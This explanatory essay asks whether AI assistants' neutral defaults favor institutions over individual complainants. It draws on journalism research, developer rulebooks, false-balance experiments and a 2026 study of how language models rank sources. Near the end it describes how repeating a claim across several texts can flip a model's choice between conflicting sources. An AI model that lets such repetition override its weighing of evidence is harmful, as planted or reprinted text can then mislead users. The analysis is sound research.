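# Does default neutrality in AI assistants favor powerful institutions over individual complainants?

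## What the question asks and how assistants are told to be neutral

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude answer questions in ordinary language. People ask them about disputes as well as facts, such as whether a company cheated its staff or whether a university's statement about a complaint is believable. Usually nobody has told the assistant which side to take, so its answer depends on defaults that its developer trained into it. *Default neutrality* is a name for those defaults in contested matters. It consists of three habits: the assistant sets out both accounts without saying which is better supported (*balanced framing*), trusts official sources, and treats unproven accusations with caution.

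Each of these habits is easy to defend on its own. A program with hundreds of millions of users could do real damage by picking sides carelessly or repeating slander, and official sources are right about most things. The worry is about the habits' combined effect when a person complains about an organization. An *institution* here is an organization with lasting resources and standing, such as an employer, company, university, hospital, police force or government body. A *complainant* is an individual, such as a whistleblower, who says that an institution, or someone it protects, has done wrong. These categories are not always clear-cut. A trade union is an institution when one of its own members complains about it, and a famous surgeon with a good lawyer may well be stronger than the small clinic she accuses.

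Suppose a nurse says that her hospital falsified staffing records, and the hospital says that an internal review found nothing wrong. Somebody asks an assistant what happened, and it replies that the nurse *alleges* falsification, that the review *found* no wrongdoing, and that the matter remains unresolved. Each clause is accurate, but "alleges" suggests that the nurse may be making it up, while "found" suggests that the hospital looked into the matter.

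### Three meanings of "favor"

Whether that reply favors the hospital depends on what "favor" means, and people who argue about this often mean different things.

In one sense, the reply favors the hospital if it leaves a reader more confident in the hospital's account than the evidence warrants. An answer that sides firmly with the hospital may be fair by this standard, because the nurse may be wrong. The standard is hard to apply in an ongoing dispute, when often nobody knows what the evidence supports.

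Another meaning concerns identity. A *label-swap test* gives the assistant the same case twice, exchanging only who the parties are, and checks whether its answer changes. In the swapped case, the hospital accuses the nurse of falsifying the records, and the nurse says she checked and found nothing wrong. If the assistant treats the nurse's self-examination as worthless and the hospital's as a finding, its answer depends on who the parties are. The test's main appeal is that it can be run without knowing who is telling the truth. But identity is sometimes informative. A hospital holds payroll data that a nurse cannot see, and she knows who was on the ward that night. A changed answer therefore shows that the assistant is sensitive to identity, but not whether that sensitivity is a mistake. Nor does an unchanged answer guarantee fair treatment, since the assistant could be unduly suspicious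 of every accuser.

The remaining meaning concerns results. Suppose the assistant treats the nurse and the hospital with the same reserve and calls their dispute "unresolved". That gives the hospital most of what it wants, because it mostly needs nothing to happen, while the nurse needs somebody to act, perhaps a regulator or a newspaper. Whether to call this bias is a question of fairness that accuracy doesn't settle. Few people think it a defect, for example, that criminal courts deliberately let doubt benefit the accused.

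None of the three requires intent. A developer could sincerely want an impartial assistant and still produce any of them.

These habits favor different parties. Balanced framing helps whichever side has the weaker evidence, caution helps whoever is accused, and only trust in official sources helps institutions because they are institutions. When an employer accuses a worker of theft, for example, caution protects the worker. People suspect that the habits together favor institutions partly because complainants are, by definition, the ones making the accusation.

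Much also depends on who is asking. If the nurse asks for help with a letter to a regulator, her request already takes a side, and the tendency of models to agree with their users (*sycophancy*) may push the answer further in her favor. The same applies to the hospital's press officer drafting a denial. Default neutrality has the most influence when the user is a bystander, such as a reporter or a patient choosing where to have an operation. Bystanders are also the people the nurse and the hospital are trying to convince. An assistant could easily favor the hospital when a bystander asks and the nurse when she asks, so a result for one kind of user may not hold for another.

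### How an answer gets made

Several things shape an assistant's answer, and any of them could tilt it. One is *pretraining*, in which the developer trains a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. The model becomes good at reproducing what appears often in that text. If forty news sites reprint the hospital's statement and the nurse's account appears in one forum post, the model trains far more on the hospital's version.

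*Preference training* comes afterwards. People, or other models, judge the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Written rules enter at this stage. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (May 2024) presented the company's first public rulebook as guidance for people doing this work. Its defaults included assuming an objective point of view and not trying to change anyone's mind. Anthropic also uses a long document in training, and *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes that document as directly shaping the model's behavior. Raters who like measured, well-sourced answers could strengthen all three habits without thinking about hospitals and nurses.

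The *system prompt* is a set of instructions placed before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. The model's developer can write one, and so can a business that builds a product on the model. Finally, in *retrieval*, the assistant searches the web or a store of documents and uses what it finds to write its answer. This lets it report on the nurse's case the day after the story breaks, long after its training ended. But it can only report what the search finds, and the hospital's account is easier to find than the nurse's because the hospital has a website and a press office.

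### The developers' written rules

The fullest of these rulebooks is the October 27 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company revised it on December 18, 2025, mainly to add principles for teenage users, and again on August 18, 2026, partly to clarify how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. The August change is relevant to complaints because a question like "Why did the hospital falsify its records?" contains an unproven premise. The October wording may therefore be out of date in places. The *Model Spec* also describes intended behavior, and OpenAI acknowledged in the October version that its production models did not yet fully match it.

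Under the October text, an assistant covering a topic with several perspectives should describe the significant ones fairly, "particularly those supported by reliable sources", and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". Read literally, this rules out false balance, which means presenting two accounts as closer in support than the evidence makes them. If the nurse has photographs of the original rota, an assistant following the rule should give her account more room than a bare denial.

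The rule pairs acceptance with evidential support, which is a problem when a claim has one without the other. For the shape of the Earth the two go together, but in a new dispute the hospital's version may be widely accepted only because the hospital published it and others repeated it. The rule doesn't cover that situation. It also doesn't define "reliable" well enough to settle whether a generally reliable hospital is still a reliable source about accusations against itself.

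OpenAI warns against "false neutrality", but only where there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective, as with whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. This exception would seldom help a complainant, because an institution that issues a denial appears to have supplied an opposing perspective. OpenAI comes closer to the complainant's worry when it writes that refusing to discuss a polarizing topic is itself a form of agenda that "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". It thus accepts the argument about unequal results when an assistant refuses to discuss a topic, but does not extend it to an assistant that discusses the topic at length and then declines to weigh the opposing views.

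The same rulebook lists, as one risk of error, that an assistant might share "inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person", which social media might then amplify. This wording protects both the ward manager, whom the nurse's accusation could damage, and the nurse, whom the hospital could damage by hinting that she is unstable. It doesn't explicitly protect the hospital, because it refers only to a "person", but a trained model may not observe that distinction.

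OpenAI forbids its models to take on the goal of "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality", with whistleblowing as an example, and no user or business customer can override this ban. An assistant that finds doctored rotas while tidying the hospital's spreadsheets should not report them to a regulator on its own initiative. The ban does not stop the nurse from asking for help with her own report. Under OpenAI's other rules, the assistant should argue one side of a question on request, and the examples include writing a critique of OpenAI itself. The ban is still not neutral in its effects, because the hospital can give an assistant its internal work knowing that the software is not supposed to inform on it.

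Developers' statements about concentrated power address much larger problems than a staffing dispute. OpenAI rules out the use of its models for persecution, mass surveillance or eroding participation in civic processes, and its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 25, 2026) states a general preference for AI whose benefits and control are not concentrated among a few. Anthropic's constitution, dated January 21, 2026, goes further in one respect by telling Claude to refuse actions that would "help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even when Anthropic makes the request, as quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the *California Law Review*. A hospital does not seize power by denying an allegation, so a clause of this kind gives little guidance on how to describe the denial. The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* makes a related criticism,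 arguing that such documents, where companies present them as instruments of governance, would benefit from engaging more explicitly with human rights principles and established business practice, which offer guidance on checking abuses of power and on structural asymmetries.

OpenAI's rules give businesses more control over the assistant than users have. Its own fixed rules rank first, then its system messages, then instructions from the "developer" (the business building on the model), then the user's. The objectivity rule sits at user level, so a business can switch it off. In one of OpenAI's examples, the developer tells the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges in the accompanying note that the person asking may not know. In ChatGPT itself, OpenAI says that customization by outside parties must not introduce biases or omissions that undermine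 users' ability to form informed opinions. But a hospital can run a staff helpline on the underlying model and instruct it to steer complaints towards human resources. A nurse who consults that helpline can give instructions only as a user, and these rank below the hospital's. Strictly speaking, this is a departure from default neutrality, since the hospital has told the assistant which side to take, but a user could easily mistake it for neutrality.

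### What the neutrality tests and the federal rules cover

Developers do test for neutrality, in the political sense of the word. For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published on October 9, 2025, the company wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, drawn from US party platforms and from cultural disputes. Each topic came in five versions, running from an emotionally charged liberal wording through a neutral one to a charged conservative wording. A second model, GPT-5 thinking, then graded the answers for five faults:

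- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's viewpoint
- voicing political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing to engage without good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean less bias. The older models o3 and GPT-4o reached 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias. Charged questions produced moderate bias, and charged liberal wording affected the answers more than charged conservative wording did. OpenAI also estimated that under 0.01% of real ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, partly because people rarely ask politically slanted questions. OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4o and both GPT-5 models from ChatGPT and scheduled o3's removal for August 2026, so the scores are now more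 useful for illustrating the method than for describing current assistants.

An assistant could do very well on this test and still favor institutions every time. If it took every employer's word over every employee's, whether the employer was an arms manufacturer or an environmental charity, its answers would lean neither left nor right. None of the five faults is defined in terms of favoring institutions over individuals. Conversely, a model with a marked partisan slant might treat nurses and hospitals completely evenly.

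The two kinds of parity probably interact. Opinion on the police, universities and large companies divides partly by party, so training that removes a political slant could make a model more or less receptive to complaints against them. The penalty for amplifying a user's charged language might also matter. People who believe an institution has wronged them often write angrily, and a model trained to stay cool with angry partisans may respond to them the same way. OpenAI published no test of this effect. It also excluded web search because, it said, retrieval and source selection involve separate systems, but trust in official sources would have much of its effect through source selection.

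US federal rules follow the same political axis. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". On December 11, White House budget director Russell Vought (2025) issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memo with instructions for carrying out the order. The memo covers only language models that federal agencies buy, and it lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing procedures, and that May the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter on applying the memo to its purchases.

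The contracts include two principles. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be nonpartisan and bars developers from intentionally encoding "partisan or ideological judgments" in outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be accurate and objective, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Vendors must provide their acceptable use policy, summary documentation of the model, user guides, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. Agencies can also ask about system prompts or request the results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics. Paired prompts resemble the label-swap test, but Vought does not ask for pairs in which an institution and an individual swap places.

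The neutrality principle would hardly apply to the nurse's case, which is not partisan, and its ban on *intentional* encoding would not cover unintended bias. The truth-seeking principle fits better. Vought observes that it will probably matter more than ideological neutrality for a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents, and a tool that summarizes staff complaints is similar. If such a tool described an unpublished internal review as though the review had settled the facts, an agency could object on grounds of truth-seeking, but it would first have to show that the summary went beyond the evidence.

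## Balanced framing: what journalism learned about giving two sides

An assistant that answers "the nurse alleges this, the hospital denies it" is using a format that newspapers adopted long ago. Critics call it "he said, she said" reporting. The reporter quotes and identifies each side but doesn't tell readers which is right. Sociologists and journalists have argued about the format for more than fifty years, and much of their debate also applies to AI assistants.

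### How reporters end up with two sides

*La objetividad como ritual estratégico*, the Spanish translation of a 1972 article by the sociologist Gaye Tuchman, describes how such a report comes about. Tuchman had observed the newsroom of a city daily that sold about 250,000 copies.

In her main example, a US senator says the United States has fallen behind the Soviet Union in developing a certain missile. The reporter can't check this before the deadline, and may never be able to. He can establish only that the senator said it, which journalists treat as a fact even if the claim itself is false. Printing the claim alone would leave readers wondering whether it was true, and some would accuse the paper of favoring the senator's party. So the reporter calls the secretary of defense, who belongs to the other party and says the claim is false. The reporter can't check that either, but after printing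 both statements, he can say he took no side and let readers decide.

In Tuchman's example, a military chief, the leader of a peace group and a government spokesman join the story over the following days, until five people have made claims that nobody has verified. Tuchman doubted that this helps anyone decide between the claims. She thought that presenting every version as potentially valid practically invites readers to choose the one they already liked.

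Reporters use the format anyway because it protects them. They usually have less than a day to learn the background and write the story. Several layers of editors can then rewrite it or reprimand them for it, and anyone it names can sue. A reporter who has quoted both sides has an answer to all of them. Tuchman called objectivity a "ritual" for this reason, meaning a routine with only a loose connection to its official purpose. She allowed that a ritual can also be the best known way of achieving that purpose. Her evidence was ten anecdotes, nine of them from her own notes at one newspaper, and in most of them journalists criticized a colleague's work. The anecdotes are good evidence of how journalists justify what they do, but they can't establish how common each practice was.

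Reporters can't treat every statement this way. Tuchman's journalists joked that if they did, they would have to write about a man and his "so-called" wife giving what "might be described as" a party at what people "generally" call their home. Reporters have to print some claims as plain facts, and these journalists had rules of thumb for choosing which ones. They assumed that most sources have an agenda, so an individual has to prove reliable over time. They also assumed that the head of an organization probably has more accurate information than other people, and that institutions have procedures that protect everyone who deals with them. These rules give a reporter grounds to trust a hospital's internal review as soon as it appears, but none to trust a nurse the reporter has never met.

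One of Tuchman's cases shows how these assumptions can harm an individual. A father came to the newsroom to protest his innocence because the authorities were about to charge him with neglect over the death of his daughter, who had cystic fibrosis. A local editor approved a story about him, but two more senior editors stopped it. They had some good reasons. For example, the story did not say whether the girl had been receiving medical treatment. But when one of them phoned the police for more information, the police refused to talk, and the editors concluded that charges were on the way. Because they believed the police would not bring charges without evidence, they took the refusal as a sign that the father had something to hide. They may have been right about him, but their trust in the police left him worse off than a "he said, she said" report would have, since that would at least have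 printed his denial.

In another case, checking a claim helped the people complaining. Tenants in a poor neighborhood had gone several days without heating in freezing weather, and the absent owner said someone was repairing the boiler at that moment. An editor phoned the building, learned that nobody was working on the boiler, and added this to the story. His superior still wanted statements from more tenants before running it because he feared a lawsuit.

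Assistants work under different conditions from reporters. They have no newspaper deadline, and they can read a hundred pages of staff rotas much faster than a reporter can. But an assistant in an ordinary conversation can't call the ward to ask who is on duty. It depends on what other people have already written down, so, like a reporter, it often faces two claims that it can't verify. Quoting both sides appeals to its developer, as it does to newspapers, because critics can't easily accuse such an answer of taking sides.

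### Officials and the first definition of a story

Sociologists have also argued that these routines favor the powerful even when every reporter is fair. Their argument draws on Howard Becker's idea of a *hierarchy of credibility*, from *Na čijoj smo strani* (the Croatian version of his 1967 essay "Whose Side Are We On?"). In any ranked group, he argued, people take for granted that those at the top have the right to define how things really are. The assumption has some basis, because information in an organization mostly flows upwards and people lower down see only part of it. But Becker thought it becomes something like a moral duty, so that respectable members of the group feel obliged to believe the people in charge.

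Becker was writing about accusations of bias against sociologists. He observed that a researcher who takes mental patients' complaints about their hospital seriously is soon called biased, while one who takes only the doctors' complaints about the patients seriously seldom is. He also thought that officials have a constant reason to mislead, because they are responsible for hospitals that don't cure people and prisons that don't reform them, and so have to hide the failures or explain them away.

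He argued all this from experience and did not count anything. His argument also can't settle a particular dispute, because the person at the top sometimes does know best. The sociologist Alvin Gouldner mocked the essay in 1968 as "underdog sociology", and many later readers took it as a call to side with the weak. Martyn Hammersley argues in *Which side was Becker on?* (2001) that they misread it. Becker wanted researchers to use their methods impartially enough that a belief they sympathized with "could be proved untrue". He also warned that tracing a claim to the speaker's interests does not show that the claim is false. In the nurse's case, neither the hospital's motive for denying the accusation nor any grudge the nurse might hold would show that either account is false.

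Becker made an exception for what he called political situations, in which subordinates have organized and have their own spokespeople. The hierarchy of credibility is then part of the dispute, and observers notice that there are two sides. A nurse's complaint may therefore get a two-sided report only if her union has taken it up.

The idea reached the study of news through *Policing the Crisis* (Hall, Critcher and colleagues, 1978), a book about the British panic over "mugging" in the early 1970s. Its explanation of why newspapers serve the powerful starts with two ordinary pressures on reporters, and it rejects the theory that rich owners are the cause. Reporters are short of time, so they rely on institutions that reliably produce news, such as courts and parliament. They also have to be impartial, so they support what they write with statements from "accredited" sources, meaning people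 who speak for a major organization or have recognized expertise. These people therefore appear in the news far more than others, and usually appear first. The book calls them the *primary definers* of a topic.

Hall and colleagues accepted that the other side gets its say, but argued that this happens only after somebody has decided what the dispute is about. This is the most useful part of their argument for judging assistants. The first interpretation "commands the field", and critics have to argue within it or seem to be changing the subject. For example, once British politicians and newspapers had defined race relations as a problem of numbers, liberals who showed that others had exaggerated the number of black immigrants were still accepting that numbers were the issue. Hall and colleagues also cited research on a large London demonstration against the Vietnam War. The press had predicted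 violence, and violence dominated the coverage afterwards, even though first-hand evidence contradicted it.

The theory probably overstates officials' power. In "Rethinking the Sociology of Journalism" (1990), Philip Schlesinger objected that official sources often contradict one another, that access to the news changes over time, and that journalists sometimes define a story themselves. Even Hall's list of accredited sources includes trade union leaders as well as employers. Defenders of the press go further. Stuart Allan's textbook *News Culture* describes, in the chapter *Making News*, the "liberal pluralist" view that competing interests clash in the media and no single set of interests wins all the time. On this view, conflicts among owners, editors and reporters keep the range of opinion wide.

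Allan also discusses a harsher theory than Hall's, the "propaganda model" of Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky (1988). They argue that the American media rely on government and corporate sources partly because these supply a steady stream of usable material at low cost, and that constant exposure then makes the same sources seem like the natural ones to consult. Allan accepts that this reliance shapes the news, but he objects to equating news with propaganda because journalists, unlike propagandists, don't ordinarily mean to deceive. He also points out that the model leaves the audience unexamined, and that some versions treat readers as passive dupes.

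Lance Bennett gave the theory a more testable form in 1990, in "Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States". According to his *indexing* hypothesis, journalists adjust the range of views in the news to the range of views among government officials. When officials stop disagreeing, critics outside government fade from the news, however many people agree with them. Bennett tested this on *New York Times* coverage of US funding for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua from 1983 to 1986. Opposition to the funding was strong in the paper while Congress was fighting the president over it, and shrank when Congress gave way, although polls continued to show that most Americans were opposed.

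Bennett studied one newspaper and one issue in foreign policy, where reporters depend on officials more than usual. In a 1996 study of the US conflict with Libya, Scott Althaus and colleagues found that the *New York Times* also took opposing views from foreign officials, so it could report opposition even when Congress voiced none. Bennett also recognized a democratic case for indexing. Voters elect members of Congress, so giving them more space than a random critic is reasonable, at least as long as they represent what voters think.

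The hospital's press office isn't elected, so that defense doesn't apply to it. If indexing extends to local disputes, the nurse's accusation will get little attention until a regulator or a politician repeats it, and then it will get plenty, even if the evidence is the same.

But institutions don't always get to speak first. If the nurse takes her photographs to a newspaper before the hospital knows about them, the first headline may be about falsified records, and the hospital will have to respond to that account. Even a conventional report can use a challenger's language. Tuchman describes a reporter who sympathized with a protest against the military draft and knew that his editors didn't. He filled his article with quotations from the protesters' speeches, and his editors accepted it as objective.

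The government can also have a large influence on how the press describes evidence that nobody disputes. In 2004, photographs from the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq became public, showing American soldiers mistreating prisoners. Bennett, Regina Lawrence and Steven Livingston found in "None Dare Call It Torture" (2006) that leading American news organizations covering the story mostly used the government's word, "abuse", and seldom "torture".

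### Climate, vaccines and false balance

In the two best-known cases of false balance, the format worked against established institutions. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff (2004), in "Balance as Bias", studied how American newspapers covered global warming. They drew a random sample of 636 articles that the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* had published between 1988 and 2002, and classified them by how they treated the human contribution to warming. These are the shares among the articles that dealt with the question:

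| How the article treated the cause of warming | Share |
|---|---|
| Roughly equal attention to human and natural causes | 52.65% |
| Both views, with more emphasis on the human contribution | 35.29% |
| Mainly doubt about the human contribution | 6.18% |
| Only the human contribution | 5.88% |

Over the same years, scientific bodies were becoming more confident that people were warming the planet. So the most common kind of article misrepresented the state of the science, even if it quoted everyone correctly. This helped a small number of dissenting scientists and the fossil fuel industry at the expense of national academies and the United Nations' climate panel, among others. But the habit could change. In a follow-up published in 2007, Maxwell Boykoff found that US newspaper coverage in 2005 and 2006 no longer differed significantly from the scientific consensus.

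The vaccine case looks more like a complaint. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and his coauthors published a paper in *The Lancet* on twelve children, and Wakefield suggested that the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine might be linked to autism. Large studies found no link, and the journal retracted the paper in 2010. In the meantime, British news organizations often set Wakefield and worried parents against health officials as two sides of an open question. "Towards a Better Map" (2003), by Ian Hargreaves, Justin Lewis and Tammy Speers, reports a public survey in which 53% of people assumed that the evidence on each side was equal because both sides had received equal coverage. Only 23% knew that most of the evidence favored the vaccine's supporters.

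Wakefield could easily have looked like a whistleblower to a reporter in 2002. He was one doctor opposing a health service, distressed families supported him, and officials were issuing denials. The practice of giving two sides misled reporters, and a rule of siding with the individual would also have misled them badly. The health service's studies supported its position, and its official standing added very little to that evidence.

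These cases suggest that balance doesn't always favor the same side. Suppose the evidence in a dispute supports one side with a probability of 80%, and an even-handed report leaves readers at 50%. Readers then give that side 30 points less credence than the evidence warrants, whoever it is. If the evidence is evenly split, balance hurts neither side. Real readers don't respond this neatly, but the example shows why balance can hurt the nurse when she has photographs and help her when she has only a suspicion.

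Whether a balanced report helps the nurse also depends on what it replaces. "She alleges, they deny" serves her worse than an accurate account of strong evidence for her claim, but better than an article that reprints the hospital's statement and leaves her out. People who think balance protects institutions usually compare it with the accurate account, while many people whom newspapers have ignored would be glad to have their side reported at all.

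Hall described a different advantage, that of choosing the question, which can remain even if a report weighs the evidence correctly. An article might accurately say that the hospital's record-keeping met the official standard, when the nurse's point was that too few people were looking after the patients. Giving both sides equal space to answer doesn't remove this advantage. Institutions can often choose the question because they have press offices and reporters already call them.

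### What two-sided reports do to readers

Balanced framing may matter little if readers look past the format and judge the evidence for themselves. Several experiments have tested whether they do, mostly by randomly assigning people to read different versions of the same article.

In "Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science" (2013), Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke assigned 327 people to read one of four articles. One article gave claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, one gave only claims against it, one gave only claims for it, and one was about something else. People who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to think that experts were divided. They seemed to be less certain because they took the two-sided format as evidence that experts disagreed.

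In three experiments on climate change, reported in "When Fairness Is Flawed" (2022), Megan Imundo and David Rapp presented an established scientific position and its denial as equally valid views. This lowered people's estimates of how far scientists agree. To test a remedy, they also gave some participants a *weight-of-evidence statement*, a description of where most of the evidence or expert opinion lies. Those participants gave less credit to the denial. Such a statement takes only a sentence or two, and the article can still quote both sides.

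Telling readers which side has more evidence may not fully correct the impression that balanced framing creates. In "Can Journalistic 'False Balance' Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?", Derek Koehler (2016) told every participant how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue. Some participants also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those readers saw less agreement among the experts and were worse at distinguishing issues with a strong consensus from those without one, even though they had the exact numbers. A vivid quotation from each side apparently weakens the effect of a statistic. An assistant that writes two matching paragraphs and then adds "most of the evidence supports the first view" may therefore leave readers thinking the evidence is more evenly split than that last sentence indicates.

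Raymond Pingree's "Effects of Unresolved Factual Disputes in the News on Epistemic Political Efficacy" (2011) tested whether leaving factual disputes open also harms readers' confidence that they can find out what is true in politics. Participants read a made-up political news story containing disputes about checkable facts. The reporter left the disputes open in some versions and said who was right in others. Among readers interested in the issues, confidence was lower when the disputes were left open. In later work with Dominique Brossard and Douglas McLeod (2014), Pingree found that readers had more accurate beliefs when the reporter settled the facts, and that they thought these stories were better journalism.

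If the same thing happens in disputes like the nurse's, it would probably favor the hospital, because a reader who concludes that nobody can know what happened is unlikely to write to a regulator. Pingree did not study complaints, so this is an inference.

The experiments have other limits. They mostly measured people's opinions right after they had read one short text, and the effects may fade. The researchers could also tell that balance was misleading because they already knew the answers to the questions they used. Nobody knows the answer in the middle of a real dispute, and an assistant that confidently picks the wrong side could do more damage than one that picks neither.

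Few studies from 2025 or 2026 test false balance or framing in assistants' answers, and even fewer test them in disputes between a person and an institution. Developers' own neutrality tests don't fill this gap. OpenAI's test of political bias penalizes one-sided answers, but not answers that treat two sides as equal when the evidence favors one. The newspaper findings may also apply only partly to assistants, because someone reading an assistant's answer can ask which side has better evidence and may get a useful reply. But a reader who has never heard of the nurse's photographs has no particular reason to ask.

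### The nurse's case written three ways

Suppose that the nurse has photographed the ward's rotas for six nights, and that they list three nurses on each shift. The hospital's official records list five for the same nights. The hospital says that the other two were agency nurses, who don't appear on ward rotas, and that an internal review found no wrongdoing. It has published neither the review nor the agency's invoices. An even-handed summary might read:

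> A nurse alleges the hospital falsified staffing records for several night shifts. The hospital denies this and says an internal review found no wrongdoing. The matter remains unresolved.

This is accurate, but it would be just as accurate if the nurse had no photographs. A reader can't tell whether her claim rests on documents or on a rumor, and doesn't learn that the hospital has an explanation somebody could check.

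Now compare a summary that starts from the hospital's press release:

> After a staff member raised concerns about how the hospital records agency nurses, the hospital reviewed its procedures and found no wrongdoing. It says patients were safe at all times. The nurse disputes the review's conclusions.

Both sides still appear, so this version might pass a simple check for balance. But the subject has changed from falsified records to the recording of agency staff, which assumes that there were agency staff to record. The nurse now appears as someone who won't accept a result. Giving her another sentence wouldn't help much if she had to use it to argue about the review. An assistant could easily produce this version just by summarizing the most detailed document its search finds.

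A third version says what each side has shown:

> Ward rotas in a nurse's photographs list three nurses per shift for six nights, while the hospital's official records list five. The hospital says the other two were agency nurses, but has not released invoices that would confirm this. It also says an internal review found no wrongdoing, but has not published the review. The photographs show that the two sets of records differ, but not why.

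This summary leaves the dispute open. It credits the nurse with a real discrepancy but doesn't treat it as proof of fraud. It also identifies the invoices as evidence that would help settle the matter. If the hospital published them and they matched its records, the same style of summary would help the hospital.

A weight-of-evidence statement has to describe the evidence itself here, because a local dispute has no scientific consensus to report. An assistant that instead counted how many officials or reviewers had reached a conclusion would mostly be counting people who work for the hospital. Describing the evidence avoids that problem, but it takes more words and depends on the assistant having found the photographs. And if the nurse had only her word and the hospital had only its denial, an honest description of what each side had shown would look much like the even-handed summary.

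## How models rank an official source against an individual

When neither side in a dispute has evidence, an assistant has little to compare except the speakers. *Source deference* is a model's tendency to accept a claim because of who supposedly made it. Researchers can measure it by showing a model contradictory claims and changing only the names attached to them. Several groups did this in 2026, though with trivia, shopping and made-up facts rather than complaints.

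### Invented facts from invented sources

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models (ones anyone can download) pairs of tables that disagreed about a single fact. In one pair, both tables describe a woman called Sarah Kim, but one lists her birth date as October 1986 and the other as August 1987. She doesn't exist, so no model could have learned her birthday in training. The researchers built 7,440 such pairs from 373 invented people, companies, buildings and other things. They also checked that, without sources, the models chose the original and altered versions about equally often.

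The sources were invented too, so that a model's opinion of, say, the *New York Times* couldn't affect the result. There were four kinds:

- government offices, such as the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights"
- newspapers with typical American newspaper names and fictional towns
- private people with common American names
- social media users, such as @GrantedMortal7505

The model then had to say when Sarah Kim was born by choosing A or B. Schuster and colleagues read off the probability it gave each letter and rescaled the two so that they added up to 100%. Their measure compares that probability with and without named sources:

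source preference = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, without sources)

Suppose a model gives answer A a 60% probability when neither table has a source, perhaps only because it tends to pick whatever comes first. Naming the civil registry above table A and a social media user above table B raises this to 72%, a source preference of 12 points for the registry. With the tables in the opposite order, the probability of the registry's answer might rise from 40% to 50%, or 10 points, so the average for this pair is 11. A positive score doesn't always mean that the answer changed, since in the first order the model would have chosen the registry's date anyway.

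Averaged over all the pairs, the models ranked government sources first, then newspapers, with private people and social media users at the bottom. Eleven of the 13 models put both institutional types above both individual types. When Schuster and colleagues reworded the instructions, that number fell to nine, but the overall order stayed the same. All 13 models also preferred a table with any named source to one marked "No source available".

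Although the models agreed on the order, the preference was sometimes small. In Gemma-3 4B, one of the smallest models, government sources had an advantage of only 3.4 points over social media users, compared with 29.6 points over a table with no source. At least with that model, a nurse may therefore gain more by putting her name to an accusation than she loses by not being an institution.

Within each type of source, the models tended to favor the newspaper with the higher circulation or the user with more followers. Age, gender and academic titles had only weak effects. Most models slightly favored women, the reverse of what several studies of human readers have found.

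Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 combinations of model and source pair, the stated preference was the opposite of the one the model had shown when it had to settle a conflict between the sources. An assistant's statement that it gives individuals and institutions equal weight is therefore weak evidence that it does.

A sensible reader might decline to choose between A and B, but most models hardly used the option "Can't be answered" when the researchers added it. Seven of the 13 gave it less than 4% on average, whether or not the tables had sources. Only two models, both Qwen2.5, gave it more than half, each in just one of those two conditions. With the option added, 11 of the 13 models still ranked the sources as they had before.

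This probably understates how often a current assistant would decline to choose. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and had to answer with a single letter or number, without reasoning first, whereas an assistant writing a paragraph can easily call a dispute "unresolved". But the result suggests that an option to abstain doesn't remove the ranking, and an assistant that calls the dispute unresolved might still favor the hospital in the rest of its paragraph.

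### When repetition beats rank

The order was easy to reverse. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against social media users who agreed with each other, and measured how much the models' preference changed compared with one user against one government office.

When two different users each had their own table, the preference moved by 33.90 points on average, and every model now favored the users. When both users' names appeared above a single table, it moved by 6.17 points and the models still favored the government. When one user's table appeared twice, with no second user, the preference moved by 30.04 points and every model again favored the user.

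So a second copy of the text had a much larger effect than a second witness. A second witness added about 4 points to the effect of a second copy (33.90 − 30.04), or about 6 points when there was no extra copy. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people have a related weakness, in that hearing a statement twice makes it seem truer.

The ranking puts an individual complainant at a disadvantage, but repetition may reverse it. If a nurse posts her account once, it ranks below a single hospital statement. If she posts it on two forums and the assistant's search finds both posts, her account may rank higher. Someone with a grudge could do the same with a false accusation, so this isn't much of a safeguard for honest complainants.

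When several people make the same complaint, the form in which their accounts reach the model may matter a lot. Suppose five nurses from the same ward saw the same altered rotas. The model reads five texts if each nurse writes her own post, but only one text with five names on it if they sign a joint letter or a reporter combines their accounts in an article. The merged-table result suggests that the extra names in a single text will add little, even though five people who saw the rotas independently are equally good evidence in either form. A joint letter might even be more convincing to a human reader, because all five had to agree on what it says.

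A widely copied press release benefits from both repetition and source ranking. Each news site that reprints it adds another copy of the same statement from one interested party, often under the name of a newspaper, which the models ranked above any individual. Schuster and colleagues didn't test repeated official statements, so this is an inference, but nothing in their results suggests that repetition helps only the weaker side.

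Search systems can delete exact duplicates, which would help. But newspapers usually rewrite press releases slightly, and the researchers note that removing duplicates is much harder in real systems than in their test. Telling the models that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice" weakened the effect but usually did not restore the original order.

### A note from a "verified source"

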